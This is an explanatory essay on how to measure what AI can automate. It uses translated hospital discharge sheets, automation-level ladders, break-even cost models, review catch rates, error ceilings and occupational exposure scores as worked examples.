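# Measuring what AI can automate, by task and by application

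## Tasks, applications and what counts as automation

Automation means using machines to do work that people used to do. For most of its history, each machine did one fixed job, and it was fairly easy to tell whether it worked. Large language models, the AI systems that write, translate, program and answer questions on request, are harder to judge. One model can attempt thousands of kinds of work, and it does some well, some badly, and many well most of the time. Researchers, companies and governments now try to measure how much work these models can take over. Their answers differ widely, partly because the models improve from month to month, and partly because the question "can AI do this work?" doesn't specify what the result is for.

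Suppose a model translates an English page about caring for a child's arm in a plaster cast into Spanish. The page says to keep the cast dry, push nothing down inside it, and go back to the hospital if the fingers turn cold or blue. The Spanish reads well but omits the sentence about the fingers. The child's mother pastes the translation into an email to a cousin abroad who asked how the boy was doing. A shop puts it on the product page for a waterproof cast cover. A hospital prints it as discharge instructions, the sheet that a family takes home after treatment.

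Most people would probably say that the model can "automate translation" for the cousin's email, that it can do so for the shop if someone takes a quick look, and that it can't for the hospital, although the model, the page and the mistake are the same in all three cases. The missing sentence makes no difference to the cousin and little to the shop, whose page exists to sell covers, but at the hospital it was the most important sentence on the page.

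The Canadian government makes a distinction of this sort for GCtranslate, its AI tool for translating federal texts between English and French. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* lists informal emails, Teams messages, personal notes and the minutes of internal meetings as suitable for AI translation. It lists regulations, Cabinet submissions, contracts, health advisories and everything meant for public release as texts in which an error could have serious consequences. The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes the tool the default for routine internal translation and requires a professional translator to review anything public-facing or written for a minister.

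### The basic terms

A task is a unit of work with an input, an output and a way to tell whether it was done well. Labour economists use a looser definition, such as David Autor's "a unit of work activity that produces output", which the research group Epoch AI quotes in its review of the literature on predicting automation. The last condition in the stricter definition matters for measurement because nobody can count successes without a way to recognise them.

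Tasks also need to be defined more narrowly than their everyday names suggest. How well a machine translates discharge instructions, for example, can depend on the target language. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) divided 34 instruction sheets issued by Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections and had both professionals and a Microsoft translation system translate them into four languages. Other translators then scored the results without knowing which version came from the machine. In Spanish, 7% of the machine's sections contained an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient, the same share as for the professionals. In Somali, 92% of the machine's sections contained such an error, against 13% of the professionals'. The system was of an older type than today's language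 models (the hospital's staff had avoided those for fear of invented content), so the numbers are a poor guide to what current models can do. Other systems have also performed unevenly across languages. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (*Multi-Method Validation*, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which ChatGPT and Google Translate roughly matched professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically serious errors in Haitian Creole.

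The success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated standard, so it depends on what counts as one attempt. The 7% error rate for Spanish is per section, but a family takes home a whole sheet. Of the machine's 34 Spanish sheets, 8 (24%) contained at least one clinically important error, so "93% of sections were fine" does not mean that 93% of families got a safe sheet. The professionals' translations had such errors in 4 sheets (12%), but with so few sheets that gap could be chance.

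The stated standard in that definition may be any that a researcher picks. One such standard is an acceptance standard, the quality an output must reach before people use it as it is. The translation trade has long used two. In light post-editing, a person corrects a machine translation only enough for readers to understand it. Full post-editing aims at a text as good as a human translation. A text that passes the light standard may be good enough for the cousin but not for the hospital. The international standard for this work, ISO 18587, is under revision. *Machine translation post editing*, from the British association of translation companies ATC, says the new draft puts more weight on what the customer needs and on assessing risk.

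An application is the setting in which someone uses a task's output. It includes what is at stake, who checks the output, and what the system may do without approval. The email, the product page and the discharge sheet are three applications of the same task.

Automation, in the strict sense, happens when the AI's output takes effect without a person doing or redoing the task. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, defines it similarly, as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. In assistance, the AI contributes but a person finishes, corrects or approves the work. If a hospital translator reads every machine-translated sheet before it goes out, the AI is assisting, even on days when the translator changes nothing. This may save a good deal of time, but the hospital still needs the translator.

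Epoch AI distinguishes between technology that performs a task, technology that makes the worker more productive at it, and technology that lowers the skill it requires. It finds that much of the literature on measuring automation does not carefully separate the three. A forecast that AI will "automate 40% of tasks" could therefore mean that 40% of tasks will no longer need a person, or that people will do them faster. Many published ratings also measure only whether a task could be automated in principle, which leaves out costs, incentives and regulation.

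Error cost is the loss that one wrong output causes when it takes effect in a given application. It is a fact about the setting, though often hard to estimate. Risk tolerance is the probability and severity of failure that the people responsible for the application will accept. Because this is their decision, two hospitals with identical patients may have different risk tolerances.

The harm a mistake can do has little to do with how bad it looks on the page. In one of the mistranslations Martos and colleagues use to illustrate their scale, parents are told to check that the "test tube", instead of the nasogastric tube, is in the right place before each feeding. They class this error as harmful to the patient. In another, a child can expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the original had changes in sensation. The second error is stranger but less dangerous, because a puzzled parent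 might well call the ward.

An average quality score can hide harmful errors. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had professional medical translators rate three tools on a five-point scale. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50, and the differences were not statistically significant. Yet the translators found five potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate and none in ChatGPT-4's. The study used only four instruction sheets and tools from September 2024, so it cannot rank the products, but its results are a reason to count harmful errors separately.

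### Degrees of automation

Engineers faced these problems decades before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and cameras. An operator at the surface could steer every movement, or hand parts of the job to a computer and supervise. Sheridan and Verplank described the range from full human control to full computer control as a ladder of ten levels, which later writers reworded and applied well beyond undersea work. The table lists the levels in the FAA's version, reversed so that the lowest comes first, with an invented hospital example for each.

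| Level | What the system does | In a hospital that translates discharge sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | A translator writes the Spanish text alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Software lists every stored translation of a phrase |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Software shows the three likeliest versions |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Software drafts the sheet, and the translator takes it from there |
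| 5 | Acts if the user approves | Software sends the draft once the translator clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Software sends the draft after ten minutes unless the translator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the user | Software sends the sheet and notifies the translator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the user only on request | Software sends the sheet and keeps a log |
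| 9 | Acts, and informs the user only if it judges this necessary | Software sends the sheet and reports only the doubtful ones |
| 10 | Acts autonomously | Software sends the sheet, and no translator hears of it |

Under the strict definition, levels up to 5 are assistance and automation begins at level 6, where the output takes effect unless a person objects. The boundary is less firm than it looks in the table. For example, a translator who approves four hundred drafts a day without reading them is formally at level 5 but effectively close to level 7.

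The same FAA chapter advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, and that higher levels suit tasks with little of either. This advice rests on a 1998 report by the US National Research Council, so the idea that stakes should limit automation is much older than the systems people now apply it to.

A single ladder of automation levels doesn't suit most jobs, because they contain several functions, and it may make sense to automate one fully and another not at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separate gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, and let the designer pick a level for each. In the hospital, software could fetch the doctor's notes, look up the family's language and translate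 the notes unaided. A person would then decide whether the translated sheet is good enough to send, and the software would deliver it to the family's phone. Such a system is highly automated in every function except deciding.

Their primary criteria for choosing the level of automation are whether the people using it stay alert, understand what is going on and keep their skills. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions are secondary. This order makes sense for cockpits and control rooms, where a person must be able to take over within seconds. For a translated email, the effects on the user matter much less, and reliability and the consequences of errors matter most.

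Separating the functions also helps in interpreting the evidence on AI. A typical test gives a model a text or a problem and scores its answer, which measures analysis and sometimes decision. The score does not show whether the model is allowed to act on its answer, because that depends on the application.

Economists took up degrees of automation later. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, note that early work in their field treated a task as either automated or not, and they model a continuum instead. In their model, the cost of accuracy rises steeply as it nears perfection, so a firm will often do best to accept less than perfect accuracy, use AI for what it can do cheaply, and pay people to do the rest. They expect this arrangement, which they call partial automation, to be the lasting outcome for many tasks. Their estimates come from computer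 vision, software that interprets images, and they extend them to language models by analogy. The argument also depends on the current cost of accuracy, which could fall.

### What differs when the model stays the same

The cousin, the shop and the hospital differ most obviously in how serious an error would be, and almost as obviously in how easily it could be reversed. The shop can correct its page in a minute, and every later customer will see the right text. Once the hospital's sheet has left the building, the staff may never learn that it was wrong.

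Some translations are also easier to check than others, and higher stakes do not make checking easier. The cousin knows the family and will question a sentence that makes no sense, but a doctor who speaks no Somali cannot read the Somali sheet. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) reports that clinicians improvise by translating the text back into English or by watching the patient's face for signs of confusion. It also describes an experiment with quality-estimation tools, which predict how good a translation is. The tools generally helped physicians judge when to rely on a translation, but they missed the most clinically severe errors.

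Permissions are the part of an application that its owner can change most easily. Switching the same model from drafting messages to sending them changes the possible consequences of a mistake but not how often the model makes one.

The American Translators Association's *Canadian government to pilot AI translation tool in six departments* reports that, during a trial, an earlier version of GCtranslate translated more than 60 million words in three months, about 3,000 pages per working day. At that rate even rare errors occur daily, and a review team of ordinary size could not read everything. But high volume also has a benefit. Li and colleagues find that spreading the fixed cost of building a good system over many users makes far more tasks worth automating and higher accuracy worth paying for.

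Finally, people tend to overestimate the quality of the human alternative. The professional translators in Seattle made clinically important errors in 20% of the Chinese sections, and 20 of their 34 Chinese sheets contained at least one. Human translation is also slow. Martos and colleagues write that a hospital may get a translation within two hours in exceptional cases, but that a wait of several days is more common, by which time the family has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language.

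For many families, the realistic alternative to a machine translation is a sheet in English, so the answer for the hospital is not a simple no. US rules require a qualified person to review machine translations of critical medical text, and the Somali results show why a hospital would want one. The case for machine translation is stronger in Spanish, where the machine made about as many errors per section as the professionals. A machine could also in principle deliver its text before the family leaves, though the Seattle study translated old instructions and did not test this. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the remaining errors do, compared with the harm of sending a family home with instructions they cannot read.

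## How the cost of errors sets the success rate a task needs

A small cost model makes this kind of comparison easier. For each arrangement, it adds the cost of the work on one page to the average loss per page from errors that get through.

Let h be what a person charges for the page, a what the AI costs, and r what a reviewer charges to check the AI's version. The person gets a share e_h of pages wrong, and the AI gets a share e wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Each error that takes effect costs L.

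A person working alone costs h + e_h·L per page, which is the fee plus the average loss from errors. Unchecked AI costs a + e·L. AI with review costs a + r + e(1 − d)L, because the reviewer charges for every page and only the errors the reviewer misses cause a loss. In selective automation, the AI handles the share s of pages on which it is most confident, with an error rate of e_s, and a person handles the rest. The average cost per page is then s(a + e_s·L) + (1 − s)(h + e_h·L).

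The table applies these formulas to the email, the product page and the discharge sheet. All the inputs are invented: h = $20, a = $1, r = $8, e_h = 1%, e = 5% and d = 80%. For selective automation, the AI keeps the 70% of pages it is most confident about and gets 1% of them wrong. Only L differs between the columns.

| Arrangement | Email (L = $5) | Product page (L = $300) | Discharge sheet (L = $50,000) |
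|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $20.05 | $23.00 | $520 |
| AI, unchecked | $1.25 | $16.00 | $2,501 |
| AI with review | $9.05 | $12.00 | $509 |
| Selective automation | $6.75 | $9.70 | $507 |

The AI makes the same mistakes in every column, but using it unchecked is the cheapest way to translate the email and by far the most expensive way to translate the discharge sheet. Fees hardly matter in the hospital column, because $500 of the $520 that a translator's sheet costs is the average loss from the translator's own errors.

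### The break-even success rate

Unchecked AI is cheaper than a person when a + e·L is less than h + e_h·L. Solving for the AI's success rate, 1 − e, gives the break-even point:

break-even success rate = 1 − e_h − (h − a)/L

The AI can have a higher error rate than the person and still cost no more overall, as long as the difference is at most the saving in fees per task divided by the cost of an error.

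For the product page, the $19 saving is about 6.3% of the $300 error cost, so the AI needs a success rate of about 92.7%, and its 95% is enough. For the discharge sheet, the same $19 is only 0.04% of the $50,000 error cost, so the AI needs about 98.96%, and 95% is not enough. For the email, any success rate is enough, because $19 is nearly four times the cost of an error. Taken literally, the model implies that the mother should send her cousin a machine translation even if it is certain to be wrong. This is a flaw in the model, which leaves out the option of not translating the email.

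Higher stakes raise the break-even rate towards 99%, the translator's own success rate, but never past it as long as the AI is cheaper. A hospital that demands 99.9% from a machine but accepts 99% from a translator therefore needs a reason other than the average cost. It may have one, because the model uses the same L for human and machine errors, and a machine's errors could be worse or harder to notice. The break-even rate also depends on how well people do the task. The professional translators in Seattle made clinically important errors far more often in Chinese than in Spanish, so the break-even rate is lower for Chinese.

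People who agree on everything else often disagree about L. They can solve the equation for L instead, and then they only need to agree on whether L is above or below the answer. With the invented figures, unchecked AI beats the translator as long as an error costs less than $475. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the break-even defect cost and measures it in working time. In one experiment Lijo cites, researchers gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients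 would accept that.

### What review is worth

The expected loss from reviewed AI is the product of three things: how often the AI fails, how often a failure gets past the checks, and how much harm follows. Halving the share of failures that get past the checks therefore reduces the expected loss as much as halving the AI's failure rate. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, base their analysis on the same formula and argue that organisations tend to spend too much on the AI's accuracy and too little on stopping its failures from taking effect.

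Paying a reviewer makes sense only if the review costs less than the damage it prevents, which is e·d·L. With the invented figures, an error must cost more than $200 to justify a review, so the product page is worth reviewing and the email isn't.

In the hospital, reviewed AI costs $509 per sheet and the translator costs $520. The AI gets 5% of sheets wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, which leaves 1% wrong, the same rate as the translator, so the $11 difference comes entirely from fees. Reviewed AI loses this advantage if the catch rate falls below about 79.6%, and at 70% a reviewed sheet costs $759. Measuring the catch rate requires trials with human reviewers, which a later section covers, rather than tests of the AI alone, because the rate depends on the reviewer, how much time the reviewer has, and how easy the errors are to see.

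The example also assumes that checking a page is much cheaper than translating it. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that whether a tool saves money depends mainly on the ratio of those two costs. Where checking is far cheaper than producing, as in copying fields out of documents, a tool saves money even if someone reviews every output. In work that consists mostly of judgement, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, so the tool doesn't save money. Checking a translated discharge sheet probably falls somewhere in between, because the reviewer has to compare every sentence with the English original.

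The cost of review and the catch rate are linked, since a reviewer who looks longer finds more. Lijo uses a formula from search theory in which, if finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). Suppose κ is five minutes and reviewers charge a dollar a minute. Then $8 pays for a catch rate of about 80%, as in the table. Ignoring the time for repairs, the hospital's total cost is lowest at about 31 minutes of checking, when the reviewer misses only 1 error in 500 and the sheet costs $37 instead of $509. Having a second reader check the translator's own sheets would similarly reduce their cost to about $48. Most of the saving therefore comes from careful checking, and using the AI saves about another $11 per sheet. Real reviewers are unlikely to catch as many errors as the formula predicts for such long checks, because someone who misreads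 a sentence the first time may well misread it again.

Lijo concludes from this model that a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate, and checks for the best length of time, lets errors through at a fixed rate that depends on the cost of checking and the cost of an error. As the AI improves, the reviewer checks less and the same number of errors get through, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with if the reviewer misses it, and checking stops being worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls to about 0.85%. A reviewer who overestimates the AI lets more errors through but finishes sooner, which looks like a saving on a timesheet.

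Finding an error and correcting it are separate steps, and either can fail. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, in which an AI flags suspect cases and people correct them. If the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and the reviewers fix 80% of those, 64% of the detectable errors get fixed. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers fixed 60% of the flagged errors, and 21 did when reviewers fixed all of them. When ordinary reviews ran alongside the AI, those numbers were 24 and 27.

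Reviewers also sometimes change output that was already right. The cost model leaves this out. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) presents a framework for judging software that reads invoices and bank statements, in which evaluators should count such cases separately.

### Selective automation

Reviewing everything spends the same effort on every page, whereas selective automation spends it where the AI is unsure. In the invented example the AI gets 5% of all pages wrong but only 1% of the 70% on which it is most confident, which leaves an error rate of about 14% on the rest. Handing those to a translator is the cheapest arrangement for the product page, at $9.70, and by a hair for the hospital, at about $507. (If the AI has to draft every page before anyone can tell which ones are doubtful, add 30 cents.)

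These costs assume that people do no worse on the pages they receive than on the average page. They may well do worse, since pages that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. If translators keep their 1% average but get 2% of the harder sheets wrong, selective automation costs the hospital $657 per sheet, far more than having translators do everything. It becomes the more expensive option once their error rate on the harder sheets passes about 1.09%. For the product page, selective automation with a 2% error rate on the harder pages costs $10.60, still less than the $12 for full review.

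Selecting by the AI's confidence also helps only if the AI is right more often when it is confident than when it is not. The section on repeated runs covers how well current models' confidence matches their accuracy.

Lonkar gives a rule for how confident is confident enough. Releasing an answer that is right with probability q costs (1 − q)L on average. Sending it to a person costs a fee c and still leaves an error with probability e_h. The answer should therefore go to a person when

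q < 1 − e_h − c/L

If a translator would redo the page for $20, the confidence threshold is about 92.3% for the product page and 98.96% for the discharge sheet, so no single threshold can suit both uses. These thresholds are almost the same as the break-even success rates, but they apply to one page at a time and leave out the AI's $1, which has already been spent.

Test scoring can use the same reasoning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently a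 slip), and 9 at 90%. With the thresholds from the translation example, it would be about 12 points for the product page and about 95 for the discharge sheet.

Most benchmarks don't score answers this way. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and the other gives partial credit. When a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, guessing is always the best policy, and they argue that this is one reason models keep making things up. Such scoring corresponds to t = 0 in their scheme, which suits the cousin's email but is badly wrong for the hospital. They agree that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept explicit thresholds, even somewhat arbitrary ones. If a benchmark reported results at several thresholds, a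 shop and a hospital could at least each look up the results for the threshold closest to its own.

Models don't necessarily follow an instruction to answer only above a given confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, a fairly small model from Google, only partly followed the thresholds it was given. A one-point rise in its confidence offset only about two thirds of a one-point rise in the threshold. Without a stated threshold, it was more likely to answer than decline unless its confidence fell below about 39%. An organisation that needs a particular threshold would probably do better to measure the model's confidence and apply the threshold itself.

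### Ceilings on failure

All of this assumes that someone can put a price on an error. For the discharge sheet, that means putting a price on the use of a child's hand. Many people would refuse to do so, or would object that the hospital saves the money while the child bears the harm. The people responsible can instead set a maximum probability of failure and choose the cheapest arrangement that stays within it.

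A ceiling on the error rate can rule out the cheapest option. Suppose the hospital also translates appointment reminders, where an error costs $100 on average. Unchecked AI is cheapest at $6 per reminder, compared with $7.70 for selective automation and $10 for full review. If the hospital has decided that at most 2% of what it sends to families may be wrong, it can't use unchecked AI and pays $1.70 more per reminder for selective automation. For discharge sheets, it might set the ceiling at 0.5%. No arrangement in the table meets that ceiling, because all of them, including the translator, leave at least 1% of sheets wrong. The hospital would just meet it with a reviewer who caught 90% of the AI's errors.

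Ceilings also make sense where a single failure could be ruinous. A 1% chance of losing $440 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $4.4 million, but a firm that can afford to lose $4.4 million may not survive losing $440 million. Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a US trading firm that installed new software in August 2012 and accidentally reactivated old code. The system traded by itself for 45 minutes and lost $440 million before anyone stopped it. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's capital, and another company later acquired it.

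Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare two approaches to deciding which cases a system should handle and which it should pass on. The first, from a 1970 paper by Chow, assigns a penalty to every case the system declines. The second, which came later, caps the average loss on the cases the system keeps and otherwise keeps as many as possible. Franc et al. prove that the best strategy under either approach is to keep the cases whose expected loss is below some threshold and pass on the others, though the way to find the threshold differs. A cap is easier to work with when errors and referrals are measured in different units, such as injuries and dollars.

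Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show how to enforce a cap on the error rate with current systems. In their setting, one AI component drafts an answer, another scores it, and the first revises it until the score passes a threshold or the attempts run out. They point out that raising the threshold reduces the number of answers that pass but doesn't guarantee a lower error rate among them, so they have human experts grade a sample of the answers the system would have released. They then use a statistical test to keep only the combinations of threshold and number of attempts whose error rate is, with high confidence, below the cap. From these, they choose the one they estimate will release the most answers.

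They tested this on questions about financial reports, with a cap of 5%. As the experts' grades accumulated, the share of questions the AI could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, while the error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores, either exceeded the cap or released at most 1.3% of answers. The AI did not change during the test, so the increase in automation came entirely from better evidence about its performance.

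It takes a lot of evidence to show that an error rate is below a low ceiling. If n checked pages contain no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. A hospital with a ceiling of 0.5% would thus need about 600 error-free pages in a row, presumably for each language, before it could stop reviewing them. The kind of error matters too. Lonkar proposes separate limits for critical items such as amounts, signs and account identifiers, so that software which turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00 can't make up for it by reading the rest of the page perfectly.

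### The cost of accuracy

The analysis so far assumes a fixed error rate for the AI, but a firm can often lower it by paying for more data, a larger model or more training. Li and colleagues base their case for partial automation on the rising cost of accuracy. In their model, the firm stops paying when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. They assume this saving is proportional to the uncertainty the improvement removes.

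To estimate the cost of accuracy, researchers trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations, with 50 runs of each. The results depended heavily on how many categories the model had to tell apart. With two categories, a small configuration could replace about 80% of the human work on the visual part of a task, and a medium one 91%. With 500 categories, these shares fell to 35% and 75%.

Li and colleagues took the accuracy that each task requires from a 2023 survey of 3,778 people. The respondents were American adults recruited through the online platform Prolific who had at least two years of work experience and said they were familiar with the relevant occupation, though Li and colleagues call them domain experts. They answered questions about visual tasks such as inspecting luggage and classifying animals. The analysis used 420 of these tasks, with about ten answers for each. Respondents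 estimated how often workers typically make mistakes and the highest error rate that would be acceptable. Li and colleagues used the typical rate as the standard an AI must meet.

Li and colleagues set the required success rate at 1 − e_h, whatever an error costs. This is nearly right for something like the discharge sheet, where the break-even rate is only 0.04 percentage points below the translator's. It is too strict for the email or the product page, so the method will miss cases where a cheaper, less accurate system would do. They mention payoffs that depend on errors as a possible extension.

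With these inputs, a firm that builds its own systems would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for 10.8% of the labour cost of the visual tasks, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full. The main obstacle is the fixed cost of each system, about $3.5 million over five years, mostly for engineers. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. If all the firms in an industry group shared a system, the share of labour cost worth automating would rise to 96.7%, and if the whole economy shared one, it would rise to 99.6%.

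These results fit poorly with Li and colleagues' expectation that partial automation will last. It dominates when each firm builds its own system, but when the whole economy shares one, full automation is the cheapest choice for 95.8% of the labour cost. Partial automation remains worthwhile under wider sharing when there are many categories to tell apart. Even when an industry group shares systems, it is the only cost-effective kind for zoologists, who may have to distinguish some 260 species, while nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners becomes fully automatic.

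Language models are closer to the shared case. Firms usually rent access to a general model and pay per use, as Li and colleagues note, so the $3.5 million and the 11% are poor guides to how much work such models could profitably automate. Language models also show diminishing returns to data and computing, so the last few points of accuracy probably cost the most for them too. But a firm that rents its model gets each improvement without paying for the training itself.

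The calculation of labour saved is harder to apply to translation because it assumes that a person can continue from the AI's partial work. When software narrows an X-ray down to three possible findings, the radiologist only has to choose among the three. But a reviewer checking a translation for missing sentences has to read the whole sheet, so the hospital pays the same $8 whether the AI gets 95% of its sheets right or 99%.

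## Expert ratings of which tasks AI could take over

The cost model requires a success rate and an error cost for each task, but nobody has measured either for most of the work in an economy. Economists have instead used ratings, which they call exposure scores. To produce them, a person or a language model reads a short description of each task and judges whether AI could help with it.

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US government database of about a thousand occupations. It lists the tasks in each occupation and links them to "detailed work activities", more general actions that occupations can share. Raters score the tasks or activities with a written rubric, and researchers combine the ratings into a score for each occupation.

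Estimates of automation risk can differ greatly depending on whether they assess whole occupations or the tasks that workers do. According to Epoch AI, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers in 2013 whether machines could fully take over 70 occupations, extrapolated to the rest, and concluded that about half of US employment was at high risk. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues started from the same ratings but looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing. They estimated that 9% of jobs across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were at high risk.

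### What the 2023 scores claim

The best-known scores for language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). The paper defines a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 sorted tasks into three groups: not exposed, exposed to a language model alone, and exposed only with additional software. A common summary score, β, counts a task that needs additional software as half exposed.

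Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 15% of US workers' tasks would go much faster with a language model alone, and 47% to 56% with software built around it. About 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. A task counted as exposed if the time it took fell by at least 50%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the researchers called this threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters would find it easy to interpret.

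The scores don't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, and they don't predict when anyone will adopt the technology. The rubric also leaves out how often the AI would fail and what a failure would cost. In the invented translation example, a page costs $20 to translate and $8 to check, so if fees reflect time, translating discharge sheets counts as exposed. That rating is correct if AI assists the translator, but unchecked AI was by far the hospital's most expensive option. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) finds that policy analysts who reuse the numbers often omit the limits Eloundou and colleagues stated.

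### Separate scales for separate obstacles

Two papers from 2026 try to include parts of the application in their ratings. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (*Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, 2026) also ask what it would take to halve a worker's time on a task, but rate three kinds of obstacle separately.

| Level | Cognitive complexity | Deployment difficulty | Regulatory restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
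| 0 | What to do is obvious | Purely digital | None |
| 1 | A manual could cover every step | Sensing or moving about, without handling objects | Customers expect a certain kind of professional |
| 2 | Needs judgement about the context | Handling objects in a controlled setting | Professional standards or liability |
| 3 | Needs a specialist | Handling objects in an unpredictable setting | A statute reserves the act for licensed people |
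| 4 | Creates knowledge that others will use | Perceiving, moving and handling at once, without pause | The act requires a person by definition, like sworn testimony |

The raters were three mid-priced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each received a rubric of about 5,200 words and a profile of the occupation, and scored 23,850 pairs of tasks and activities. When the models disagreed, each read the others' reasoning and scored the pair again, and the majority score became final.

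Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga keep the three scales separate. They set a limit on each and add up the working time of the tasks that fall within all three limits. With limits of 2 for cognitive complexity, 0 for deployment and 1 for regulation, the total is 40.2% of US working time.

One example is a chiropractor's task of diagnosing health problems by reviewing histories, examining patients and interpreting X-rays. O\*NET links it to three activities. Gathering information from histories scores 2 for complexity, 1 for deployment and 1 for regulation, while examining the patient and making the diagnosis both score 3 on every scale. None of the three is within the limits, but gathering information would be if the deployment limit rose to 1, so splitting the task shows where AI could help first.

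The same example shows how hard the regulatory scale is to apply. The scale measures whether the rules stop a licensed professional from using AI. According to the paper, a doctor who uses AI to interpret scans still makes the diagnosis, which should lower the score from 3 to 2, but the chiropractor's diagnosis gets a 3 anyway. Because a low score means only that a professional may use AI's help, the 40.2% is an estimate of how much work AI could assist with, and is weak evidence of how much it could automate.

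Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tried a fourth scale, for the consequences of failure, but dropped it for three reasons. High stakes can speed up adoption if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. The scale also mixed up how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. The effect of the stakes also depends on how easily someone can check the output, which varies between professions and changes over time. These are good reasons to leave the consequences of failure out of a general list of tasks, but without that information, readers can't use the ratings to calculate a break-even success rate.

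### Crossing capability with risk

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, include the consequences of failure. Their Tech-Risk Dual-Factor Model gives each of O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities a technical score and a risk score. The technical score is 0 if a person has to be involved, 1 if the work needs custom links to other systems, 2 if it needs tools such as web search, and 3 if a language model can do it unaided. The risk score runs from 1 for easily fixed typos to 5 for danger to life or bankruptcy, with 3 for a moderate loss, such as one client, and 4 for something like a lawsuit.

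Four fairly small open models did the scoring, and Gao and Huang rounded the averages. They also had 31 experts in technology, law and management rate a sample of 100 activities. A grid then converts each pair of scores into an "automation index":

| Technical score | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
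| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task's index is the lowest index among its activities, and an occupation's index is the average across its tasks, weighted by importance. Gao and Huang give the example of a hypothetical task with five activities. Four involve generating simple text at low risk, so each scores 3 for technology, at most 2 for risk, and 1.0 on the index. The fifth could kill someone, so it scores 5 for risk and 0 on the index. The average would be 0.8, but the task gets 0 because a person has to stay involved.

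By this measure, 41 of 923 occupations (4.4%) score 0.6 or more, and just over half score below 0.3. Data scientists score highest at 0.71, followed by editors at 0.70. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both score 0.

The meaning of these numbers is unclear. Gao and Huang define the index as the probability that AI will fully automate an activity within one to three years. But they explain the 0.3 for risky activities as the point where AI becomes an assistant to a human reviewer, and they later call the index a measure of relative vulnerability, not a forecast. An activity with a 30% chance of full automation is very different from one that AI will only ever assist, but both get the same score.

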